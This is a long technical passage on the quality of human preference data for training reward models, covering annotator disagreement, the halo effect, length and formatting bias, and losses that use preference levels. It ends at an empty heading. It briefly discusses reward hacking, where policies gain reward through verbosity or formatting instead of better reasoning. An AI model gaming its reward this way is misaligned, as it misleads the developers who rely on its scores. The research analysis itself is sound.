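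Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem of annotator disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether the gap between two responses' scores could identify pairs that sharply divided annotators, using a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458. Training on every individual label gave 0.438, so keeping all the labels is not enough if the model outputs only one number per response. A model that predicted both an average score and how much people's scores would vary reached 0.615, with almost the same accuracy at picking the preferred response.

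Voting can also produce the wrong label when the disagreement does come from a mistake. If two annotators miss a false claim and a third catches it by looking it up, the third is the outlier. NVIDIA's rule would discard the third annotator's score whenever three other annotators agree more closely with one another. Sending such pairs to a specialist would be better.

Apple uses disagreement to choose prompts for reinforcement learning. It trained a separate reward model to estimate each prompt's "cohesion", meaning how well the preference labels and helpfulness grades fit together, and then selected the prompts with the highest cohesion from among those with similar meanings. Human graders' overall satisfaction was 1.3–2.0% higher across various locales than with the previous prompt set. Choosing among similar prompts should preserve the range of topics, but within each topic it favours requests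 on which people's judgements are easy to predict.

### The halo effect

Apple's attribute grades could help explain an annotator's choice if the annotator judges each quality separately. But an annotator who likes a response may give it higher grades for everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to a 1920 paper by Edward Thorndike.

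Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and an annotator prefers the longer one because it looks thorough. The annotator is also unsure about a claim in the shorter answer, so they mark that answer as having a minor truthfulness issue. The choice then appears to have been based on accuracy, when it was based on length. A developer who relies on the grades to rule out length bias would wrongly conclude that there was none here.

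In MultiPref, annotators' overall choices match their own attribute comparisons much more closely than they match other annotators' comparisons. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted an annotator's overall choice using the rule that a response wins if it is better on helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness and worse on none of them. The rule contradicted the annotator's choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%) when applied to that person's own comparisons on these attributes, and in 780 cases (28.8%) when applied to the average of the other three annotators' comparisons. Using one other annotator instead of the average gave a similar gap.

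Only part of that gap is a halo effect. An annotator who finds one answer more truthful and chooses it for that reason will also give grades that match the choice, and people can sincerely disagree about what is helpful. But annotators' own grades contradict their choices so rarely that they are almost useless for checking those choices.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to isolating the halo. They showed crowdworkers some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made these responses irrelevant but didn't change whether their claims were true. They told the crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses. They did not report more repetition or refusals, which are easier to see, so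 the halo seems to be strongest for the errors that take the most work to check.

Tone can also distort truthfulness grades, making assertive responses look more accurate than cautious ones even when they contain more errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and his co-authors told models to write cautiously or assertively, and compared the crowdworkers' grades with their own careful check of a sample. Excluding refusals, the crowdworkers found factual errors in 7.1% of cautious responses and 2.2% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 12.5% and 24.6%.

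The halo effect probably influences some attributes more than others. HelpSteer2's verbosity scale has no good or bad end, and its ratings hardly correlate with helpfulness (0.06). Apple's verbosity grade has a favourable answer, "just right", which annotators can give to a response because they like it in other ways. Asking annotators to judge length instead of describing it therefore makes the grade more prone to the effect.

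Language models have this problem too. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, had models grade the factual consistency of news summaries. They compared summaries that humans had graded similarly for consistency and other qualities with summaries whose consistency grade was very different from the others. The models' correlation with the human grades differed between the two groups by 0.12 to 0.22, which suggests that the other qualities influenced the models' grades. For a method that splits each summary into small claims and checks each one against the article, the difference was only 0.05 to 0.06 and not statistically significant.

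### Keeping grades and choices apart

The easiest remedy is to ask for the grades before the choice, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2-Preference, so that the annotator has no recorded decision to justify. This does not prevent a halo effect, because people form an impression while reading. Grading first also changes the choice. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, some people checked for specific errors before scoring overall quality. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the scores of people who had not seen the list of errors. A developer may welcome this if annotators would otherwise pay too little attention to truthfulness, but the choice is then a less accurate record of what people prefer when nobody tells them what to look for.

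Having different people grade the responses and judge their overall quality is more effective. Hosking and colleagues barred anyone who graded errors from also scoring overall quality. One person's liking for a response then can't affect both the grades and the score, although it can still affect several grades by the same person. The main obstacle is cost, because the researchers paid £0.30 per pair for overall scores and £0.60 for checking errors. A developer who can't afford this for every record could do it for a few hundred and compare the two sets of grades. If truthfulness grades from separate annotators explain the choices much less well than the choosers' own grades do, the choosers' grades should be treated with caution throughout the dataset.

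The best way to improve truthfulness labels is to have annotators check the facts, but telling them to do so is not enough. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in assertive responses had been told to use Wikipedia or Google, and to judge each quality separately where possible. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA encouraged internet searches and prohibited language models. A stricter rule would require annotators to list the claims they checked, with a source for each, before they could select "no issue". This takes longer, so it makes sense to start with the responses where a false claim would do the most harm.

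## Checking whether length or style explains the preferences

If the longer response usually wins in a batch of labels, annotators may have rewarded length or something that goes along with it. Suppose every pair compares a response of about 300 words from a strong model with one of about 120 words from a weaker model. If annotators care only about accuracy, and the strong model is more accurate in 75% of the pairs, the longer response wins 75% of the time. Annotators who ignored accuracy and picked the longer response 75% of the time would produce the same win rate. Because length and accuracy go together in these pairs, the choices alone cannot show which one annotators rewarded, a problem statisticians call confounding.

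### Why longer responses win

Longer responses may win because they contain more of what the user wants, because stronger models tend to write more, or because annotators favour length itself. Only the last of these is plainly an error. If a longer answer covers a side effect that the shorter one omits, the annotator is right to prefer it. If stronger models write more, annotators may judge every pair correctly, but a reward model trained on their labels can still learn to favour length.

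Length probably influences annotators most when they are in a hurry. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons annotators rely on superficial features, and recommends flagging unusually fast annotations for review.

All three causes can operate in one batch, but they leave different traces:

| Cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Longer responses contain more that users want | The advantage shrinks when both answers are equally complete |
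| Stronger models write more | The advantage shrinks when both answers come from the same model |
| Bulk impresses annotators | The advantage survives both checks and is larger in hurried labels |

### Is a preference for length a bias?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges' apparent preference for longer responses reflects more basic properties of those responses. They split quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the prompt.

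To check whether length or style explained GPT-4's preferences, the researchers had it compare its own ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, lost more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details lost too. When the researchers asked for more detail, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. GPT-4 therefore did not prefer answers merely because they were longer.

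People may not judge answers the way GPT-4 does. In one of the paper's examples, where someone asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 picked an answer of several hundred words, while human voters preferred a concise one. Entropy is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a digression on the history of haiku adds information to a reply that should contain only a haiku. Asking for detail can make an answer longer, more complete and better reasoned, so the experiment did not entirely isolate the effect of information.

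Hu and colleagues still want to keep length out of evaluations, so they compare each response with a reference answer of similar length. This is a reasonable way to find out which of two models makes better use of the same space, but it is less suitable for a reward model, which has to compare thin answers with full ones. If the extra words add information the user wanted, removing the effect of length also removes the credit for that information.

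A preference for longer responses is a bias only when the extra length adds nothing the user wanted, and win rates alone are not enough to identify those cases.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, also accepted that length may be worth rewarding because longer answers can be more informative, but they were concerned that reward models learned little else. They trained reward models on three datasets and used each to train a seven-billion-parameter policy. They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a set target.

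| | WebGPT (human choices) | Stack (upvotes on a technical forum) | RLCD (machine-made preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the policy's reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
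| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In WebGPT, the annotators leaned only slightly towards longer answers, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Length is easy to learn, but the other reasons for people's choices were hard to learn, and the reward model picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of held-out pairs. Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual pairs during training. When the model was most confident, it mostly favoured the longer response, and it did so in the great majority of its confident mistakes.

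The win rates may be biased towards longer answers because the judges were language models, which may favour length. But the judges responded to more than length. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and took the longest, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer on average than those of the policies trained on length. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty kept those policies from repeating themselves and pushed them towards more descriptive answers.

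A reward model can learn a preference for formatting in the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every response containing bold type or lists from their preference data, then added a few pairs that were identical except that the preferred response had a list. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold-type pairs raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Because these pairs differed only in formatting, ordinary data would probably have a weaker effect per pair. Still, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain only about seven of them, too few to notice in an average. An audit that finds no formatting bias in the labels therefore doesn't show that the trained model is free of it.

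Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it is easier for a policy to produce more words or more elaborate formatting than to improve its reasoning.

### Length, tone and formatting in older data

The link between length and quality differs greatly between datasets. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness ratings was 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. The correlation between character count and helpfulness fell from 0.20 to 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less. But the average response also grew from about 500 characters to about 1,500. More detail often improves a terse answer more than a full one, so the correlation could have fallen even if annotators judged as before. Hosking and colleagues saw this pattern in their ratings, where quality scores rose with length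 until repetition became a problem.

HelpSteer also suggests why verbosity and helpfulness were correlated. The correctness rating has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness and alone accounts for 72.7% of its variance. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises that figure only to 73.0%, so verbosity provides almost no information about helpfulness beyond what correctness provides. Wang and colleagues define correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, so a longer answer can earn a higher rating by leaving less out. This fits the idea that annotators prefer longer answers for their content, though the numbers would look the same if length impressed annotators and led them to raise both the correctness and helpfulness ratings.

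Tone is even harder to separate from quality. Hosking and colleagues found that a response's quality score had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive it seemed and 0.53 with the complexity of its language. They could not say whether an assertive tone raised the scores or good answers came across as more assertive. They also could not change the tone without changing other things, since telling the models to write cautiously raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

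Zhang and colleagues compared the length and formatting of winning and losing responses in several datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. People and GPT-4 both favoured bold type, lists and exclamation marks, GPT-4 usually more strongly. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. The differences between winning and losing responses were smaller in UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from averaging GPT-4's four grades. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grading specific qualities first may reduce the influence of format. That would be encouraging for Apple's form, but the comparison is weak evidence because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

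The researchers used a better test for machine judges. They took responses with one kind of formatting, removed only that formatting, and asked each judge to choose between the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. Both versions had the same content, so content cannot explain these choices. The study did not repeat this test with people.

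### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer audits look for features that earlier researchers had not thought to check. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on seven datasets to find the most common differences between paired responses. A language model described each difference in words, and the researchers then estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of being preferred, with the difference in word count held fixed.

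In the Arena data, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold type was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. Length cannot explain this, but differences between models might. The analysis didn't hold the model fixed, so if better models on Arena also used more Markdown, their better content would account for part of the 19 points. Movva and colleagues warn that the features they find may not cause people's choices. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where formatting may well matter less.

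The same audit suggests that no single rule about tone would suit every dataset. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 models, responses that asserted definitive opinions instead of staying neutral lost 8 points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, come closest to separating length from the model that wrote the response. They used PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated up to four responses to the same prompt from 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt, adjusting for the model, the position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. Length still had the strongest association with ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with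 a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings.

Later in each conversation, people rated two answers from the same model, and longer answers again tended to get higher ratings, by 1.8 points per standard deviation. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain the link between length and ratings. We can't tell from the smaller figure how much they explain, because two answers from one model may also differ less in length.

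The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer longer answers for their content or for their length alone. People rated longer answers as more "factual and informative", although the density of names and numbers had almost no association with this rating. The question combines two qualities, and a longer answer may well be more informative without being more factual. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. These figures are probably too low, since the automatic search found only about a fifth of such requests. Chen and colleagues also found that people who had asked for brevity in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings, so at least part of the effect seems to be a preference that people hold and can describe.

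PRISM dates from late 2023, and half of its answers had 57 words or fewer, so a preference for 100-word answers over 50-word ones in its data is not evidence that people prefer 1,000 words to 500.

### An audit of 1,000 pairs

Apple's grades allow a more direct check. The following audit is invented, but a developer could run it on any dataset in this format. The longer response wins 640 of 1,000 pairs. The analyst sorts the pairs by which response has better grades for truthfulness and instruction-following. For simplicity, no response is ahead on one of these grades and behind on the other.

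| Grades of the longer response | Pairs | Longer response wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Tied | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Worse | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 640 | 64% |

The longer response is graded higher than the shorter one twice as often as it is graded lower, which explains part of its success. If the 600 pairs with unequal grades had split evenly and the win rate within each group had stayed the same, the longer response would have won 255 + 90 + 240 = 585 pairs, for an overall win rate of 58.5% instead of 64%.

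The longer response's 60% win rate among the ties is suspicious. Neither response in these 400 pairs is better on truthfulness or instruction-following, so without any preference for length the longer one should win about 200. It wins 240, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 65%.

However, some of those 240 wins are legitimate. If the annotator marked the shorter response "too short", the preference for the longer one is a preference for length that the reward model ought to learn. The verbosity grades divide the ties further:

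| Verbosity grades in the tied pairs | Pairs | Longer response wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter "too short", longer "just right" | 120 | 100 | 83% |
| Both "just right" | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| Shorter "just right", longer "too verbose" | 80 | 24 | 30% |

Where both responses have a suitable length, the longer one wins 116 times, 16 more than an even split. The confidence interval for its win rate is now 51% to 65%, so the true preference could be negligible or fairly strong. An analyst who looked only at the first table would have treated all the ties as one problem, and might have trained the reward model to penalize length in the 120 pairs where annotators wanted longer responses.

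The preference levels can help explain the 16 extra wins. If annotators used length to settle pairs they considered equal, most of these wins should be "negligibly better". If many are "significantly better", the longer responses probably had some quality that the grades didn't capture, and someone should read them.

Because of the halo effect, an annotator who is impressed by a long answer may also mark the other one "too short". In the worst case, the 40 wins above an even split in the table's first row are also suspect, which raises the total number of suspect wins from 16 to 56. Having different people grade length, even on a sample of the responses, would narrow this range.

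### The same check as a regression

Tables become unwieldy with more than two or three features, because each extra split leaves fewer pairs in every row. A logistic regression estimates all the effects together. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. For the first table, it gives:

log-odds(longer response wins) = 0.42 + 1.29 × g

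Here g is 1 if the longer response has better grades, 0 if the grades tie and −1 if the longer response has worse grades. The formula reproduces the win rates of 85%, 60% and 30%. Being longer adds 0.42 and having better grades adds 1.29, about three times as much.

For real data, the analyst can predict whether the annotator chose the first response from the differences between the two:

log-odds(first response chosen) = a + b₁ΔL + b₂ΔF + b₃ΔT + b₄ΔI + b₅ΔH + b₆ΔS + b₇ΔV

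Each Δ is the first response's value minus the second's:

- L is the logarithm of the word count, so that going from 50 to 100 words counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000.
- F is the amount of formatting, for instance the number of headings, list items and bold phrases.
- T, I and H are the grades for truthfulness, instruction-following and harmlessness, with 0 for a major issue, 1 for a minor issue and 2 for no issue.
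- S is 1 if the response is "too short" and V is 1 if it is "too verbose". Otherwise they are 0.

The constant a measures any preference for the response shown first. The regression is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of named features in place of the network's score. If several models wrote the responses, as in Apple's model committee, the regression also needs a term for each model, like those Chen and colleagues used. Without these terms, the coefficients for length and formatting would also reflect other differences between wordy and terse models.

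The regression is worth fitting both with and without S and V. Without them, b₁ measures the whole preference for length at equal truthfulness, instruction-following and harmlessness, including the part users want. With them, b₁ measures only the part that the verbosity grades don't account for. If b₁ falls almost to zero when S and V are added, and the verbosity grades are sound, then most of the length preference is a preference for suitable length.

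Even a well-fitted regression can attribute the effect of something else to length, because Apple's three-point scales miss small differences. Suppose that in the 200 pairs where both responses were "just right", a small advantage in accuracy, too slight to change a grade, raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 85%. If the longer response has this advantage in 46 more pairs than the shorter one does, it gains 46 × 0.35 ≈ 16 wins, which would explain the whole excess without any preference for length.

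Other qualities, such as clarity or originality, have no grade in Apple's format. If longer answers tend to be clearer, b₁ will include the value of clarity, however many pairs the developer collects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data alone cannot fully establish which features people value and which merely accompany them. They note that length is especially difficult because it can reflect several influences at once.

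The halo effect distorts the estimate in the opposite direction: where bulk has also raised the truthfulness grades, b₁ comes out too low.

A single coefficient can also hide preferences that cancel out. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report that the chosen texts in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. A gap this small could mean that annotators hardly cared about length, or that they wanted long answers to some prompts and short ones to others. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. An analyst should therefore estimate b₁ separately for different kinds of request, such as quick factual questions and requests for a report.

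A developer can settle some of these doubts with a small experiment before reweighting the data or penalising length. To test formatting, the developer can remove the headings and bold type from a response, then show the plain version to half of the annotators and the original to the other half, with the same competing response each time. Any difference in win rate is then due to the formatting. Length is harder to change in isolation, but an editor can cut repetition and filler from the longer response while keeping every useful statement. If the original still wins more often than the edited version, annotators are rewarding the repetition and filler.

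## Training the preference score on strong and weak preferences

The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response was preferred, so a "negligibly better" pair has the same influence as a "significantly better" one. Meta, NVIDIA and Apple have each published a different way of adding the preference level to the loss.

### Four losses

In the formulas below, d is the score gap and σ is the sigmoid function. The plain loss for one record is:

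−log σ(d)

A single record pushes its two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(d), called its correction. The correction never reaches zero, so the record keeps pushing the scores apart however wide the gap d already is.

For Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap:

−log σ(d − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists one set of margins that Meta tried: 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". With m = 3, the chosen response must lead by three points before the loss falls to 0.69, the value that the plain loss gives to a tie. With m = 0, the formula is the plain loss. These margins therefore increase the lead needed for strong preferences without reducing it for the weakest ones.

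Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA moved the strength outside the logarithm and called the result the scaled loss:

−m log σ(d)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is like showing the model a "better" pair twice and a "much better" pair three times.

Apple changes the target. Plain training treats the recorded choice as certain, while Apple's soft-label loss gives it a probability p that depends on the preference level:

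−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Since log σ(−d) equals log σ(d) − d, this simplifies to −log σ(d) + (1 − p)d. Apple's loss is therefore the plain loss plus a penalty of 1 − p per point of score gap, which is larger for weak preferences. The correction is p − σ(d), which is zero when d = log(p / (1 − p)).

| Preference level | Apple's target p | Gap with the smallest loss | Smallest possible loss | Correction at a gap of 0 |
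|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.199 | 0.45 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.423 | 0.35 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.562 | 0.25 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.647 | 0.15 |

When the gap between the two scores exceeds the value in the third column, the correction becomes negative and training pulls the scores back together. Under the other three losses, a single record never pulls the scores together.

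If 100 people judge the same pair and 85 choose response A, the average plain loss over their 100 records equals the soft-label loss with p = 0.85, and the gap settles at 1.73. A soft label stands in for the disagreement that would have appeared if more people had judged the pair.

The last column shows that Apple's loss and NVIDIA's scaled loss start out alike. At a gap of zero, both give the strongest preferences three times the correction of the weakest. Their differences matter only once the gaps have grown.

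### One record under each loss

In the record about why the sky is blue, the annotator marked the two-sentence answer "better" than the long one. If the chosen response scores 1.2 partway through training and the rejected one scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8. For the level "better", p is 0.85, and m is 2 in both the margin loss and the scaled loss.

| Loss | Value at a gap of 0.8 | Correction at 0.8 | Correction at a gap of 3 |
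|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.371 | 0.310 | 0.047 |
| Soft label | 0.491 | 0.160 | −0.103 |
| Scaled | 0.742 | 0.620 | 0.095 |
| Margin | 1.463 | 0.769 | 0.269 |

The plain loss has the lowest value here, but these values don't show which loss is best. The scaled value is twice the plain one only because its formula multiplies by 2. The soft-label value can fall by only 0.068, because 0.423 would remain even at the ideal gap. The margin value depends on the size of the handicap. To compare the losses, a developer has to train a model with each one and measure how well each model ranks new pairs.

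Wang and colleagues use loss values to explain why the margin might do harm. When the annotator's preference is strong (m = 3) and the model correctly scores the chosen response one point higher, the margin loss is still 2.13. They suggest that a loss this high could push the model away from correct predictions. The corrections don't support this explanation very well. The correction for that pair is similar under the margin loss (0.88) and the scaled loss (0.81), and both widen a gap that already has the right sign.

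The two losses differ more at the extremes. If the model scores the worse response in a strong pair three points higher, the scaled loss gives a correction of 2.86 and the margin loss gives 1.00. If it scores the better response three points higher, the corrections are 0.14 for the scaled loss and 0.50 for the margin loss. The scaled loss therefore corrects serious mistakes more strongly and does less to widen gaps that are already wide.

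The choice of loss can change which response scores higher. Suppose 60 people find A slightly better than B, and 40 find B much better than A. A scores higher under the plain and margin losses. The scaled loss gives each of the 40 strong preferences three times the weight of a slight one, so B scores higher, with a total weight of 40 × 3 = 120 against 60 for A. With Apple's targets for its second-weakest and strongest levels, the average target for A is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47, which is just under half, so B scores slightly higher. Before looking at benchmark scores, a developer should decide whether strong preferences ought to outweigh a majority.

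### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on the same 6,766 pairs with three of these losses, trying three learning rates for each. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in four categories and averages the four category scores to get an overall score. In a second set of runs, they started from a model already trained to predict the 0-to-4 helpfulness ratings.

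| Loss | From the original model | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness model scored 93.0 before any training on preferences, and only the scaled loss improved on that score. These figures compare losses under matched conditions in 2024 and don't show how good reward models are today.

In the runs from the original model, the scaled loss beat the plain loss on difficult chat comparisons (83.5 against 80.3) and on safety (93.2 against 90.5), but it scored lower on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9).

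A lead of 1.2 points is also fairly small. The researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, which favours lucky results, and they report only one score per setting. When they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark and trained again, the best model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Either the overlap had raised the score slightly, or retraining alone can shift it by that much.

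Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss function. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which annotators had disagreed widely, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar, it fell further to 92.3.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers used the same three formulas to train a policy directly on the pairs. On Arena-Hard, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers to difficult prompts, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about three points.

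NVIDIA did not test soft labels. Apple reports that they worked better than Llama 2's margin, but gives no figures.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Plain training remains common. NVIDIA used it again in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) for a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on human pairs. Meta collected four preference levels for Llama 3 but used them only to filter pairs. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded the other pairs.

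*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" whose values are 1, 3 and 10, but the formula multiplies the loss by these numbers, so it is actually a scaled loss. Its scale is much steeper than NVIDIA's, with one strong pair counting as much as ten weak ones.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested soft labels against the margin and scaled losses. They also propose a fourth method, which learns from the data where one preference level ends and the next begins. Suppose the model has learned that "better" covers gaps from 1.5 to 2.5. At a gap of 0.8, the probability that the annotator says "better" is:

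σ(2.5 − 0.8) − σ(1.5 − 0.8) = 0.85 − 0.67 = 0.18

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and it is smallest at a gap of 2, the middle of the range. The highest level has no upper boundary, so its formula becomes Llama 2's margin loss, except that the model learns the margin instead of the developer picking it.

The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two NVIDIA datasets. Their average RewardBench scores, as percentages, were:

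| Data and starting model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Learned boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

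Soft labels beat the margin in only two of the six settings on each of two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which is weak support for Apple's claim. The scaled loss beat the margin in five settings on RewardBench but in only two on RM-Bench. Much of this could be chance, because each setting was run only once, and soft labels moved from last place to first on the same data when only the starting model changed. The training also ran for eight passes over the data instead of the usual one, which risks overfitting.

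Learned boundaries did best overall, and they also seemed to make errors less serious. On HelpSteer2 with Llama, a plain model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points, while the model with learned boundaries ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5. The smaller number of errors is good evidence for the method, but their smaller size is harder to interpret. The plain loss doesn't stop score gaps from growing on both correctly and wrongly ranked pairs, while the new method includes a penalty that keeps its scale small. A fair comparison would divide the size of each model's errors by its typical gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

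Another of their experiments suggests that the exact preference level matters little for ranking. Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label up or down one level at random, and the average RewardBench score hardly changed. They attribute this to the learned boundaries, which can adjust to distorted labels. The score may also have held steady because RewardBench only checks which response scores higher, and a one-level shift rarely reverses a preference.

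### Reading a preference level as a share of people

Liu and colleagues give a firmer justification for soft labels. They interpret the target as the share of a population that would prefer the response, and assume that different annotators' labels for a pair average to the true share. If 80% of people prefer A and the only labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, the assumption holds when, for example, 60% of annotators give a 1 and the other 40% give a 0.5 for a tie, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

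Under this assumption, graded labels and yes-or-no labels have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they would produce the same model. Graded labels help when data are limited because they vary less around the true share. Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels give the model no more room to fit random noise than yes-or-no labels do, and usually less.

Their experiments show a clear benefit, though without human annotators. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the true share for each pair, generated labels from it, and trained two small models five times on each kind of label. Accuracy on RewardBench was:

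| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of pairs, making a quarter of them ties raised accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset by about one point for both models. It also raised Gemma's RewardBench score from 83.2% to 84.9% but left Llama's unchanged. Training on ties alone failed completely, because a model can satisfy them all by giving every response the same score.

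The simulated labels met the averaging assumption by design, but human labels may not. An annotator who marks "slightly better" is usually describing how much better the response is, not estimating how many people would agree. Annotators from different companies also use the levels differently, as NVIDIA's data showed. Liu and colleagues therefore propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This would give the rating a definite meaning, but it would also ask annotators to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

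### Pairs with the wrong winner

Preference levels don't help when an annotator confidently picks the wrong response. The simplest protection is label smoothing, which gives every pair the same target slightly below 1. With a target of 0.95, training on a pair doesn't push its score gap beyond 2.94, but label smoothing treats careful and careless labels alike.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, set a separate target for each pair. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, averaged the ten score gaps for each pair, and used the sigmoid of that average as the target. An average gap of 2 gives a target of 0.88. An average gap of −1 gives 0.27, which partly reverses the recorded choice.

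For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning that the models on average gave a higher score to the response labelled as worse, even though they had been trained on that label. To check whether the labels or the scores were right, the researchers had GPT-4 judge another set of pairs. Its judgment matched the human label for 96% of the pairs with the highest average gaps, but for only 16% of those with the lowest. A model trained on just the lowest fifth of the training pairs did worse than chance, and reversing those labels made the pairs about as useful as ordinary data.

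Policies trained with these targets also did better. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 harmful prompts, the new policy beat a policy from plain training 69 times and lost 7 times. On prompts that tested helpfulness, it won 24 times and lost 16.

The method can reinforce a bias towards length in the training data. If all ten models have learned to prefer long answers, a pair in which the annotator sensibly chose the short one will look mislabelled, and the new target will weaken or reverse the annotator's preference. The study does not test for this. On Arena-Hard, the average response grew from 338 tokens to 386, which may reflect more useful detail or a stronger length bias. Before reversing any labels, a developer should check how often the annotator chose the shorter response in pairs where the models' scores favour the other one, and have people reread a sample of those pairs.

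### Choosing the targets

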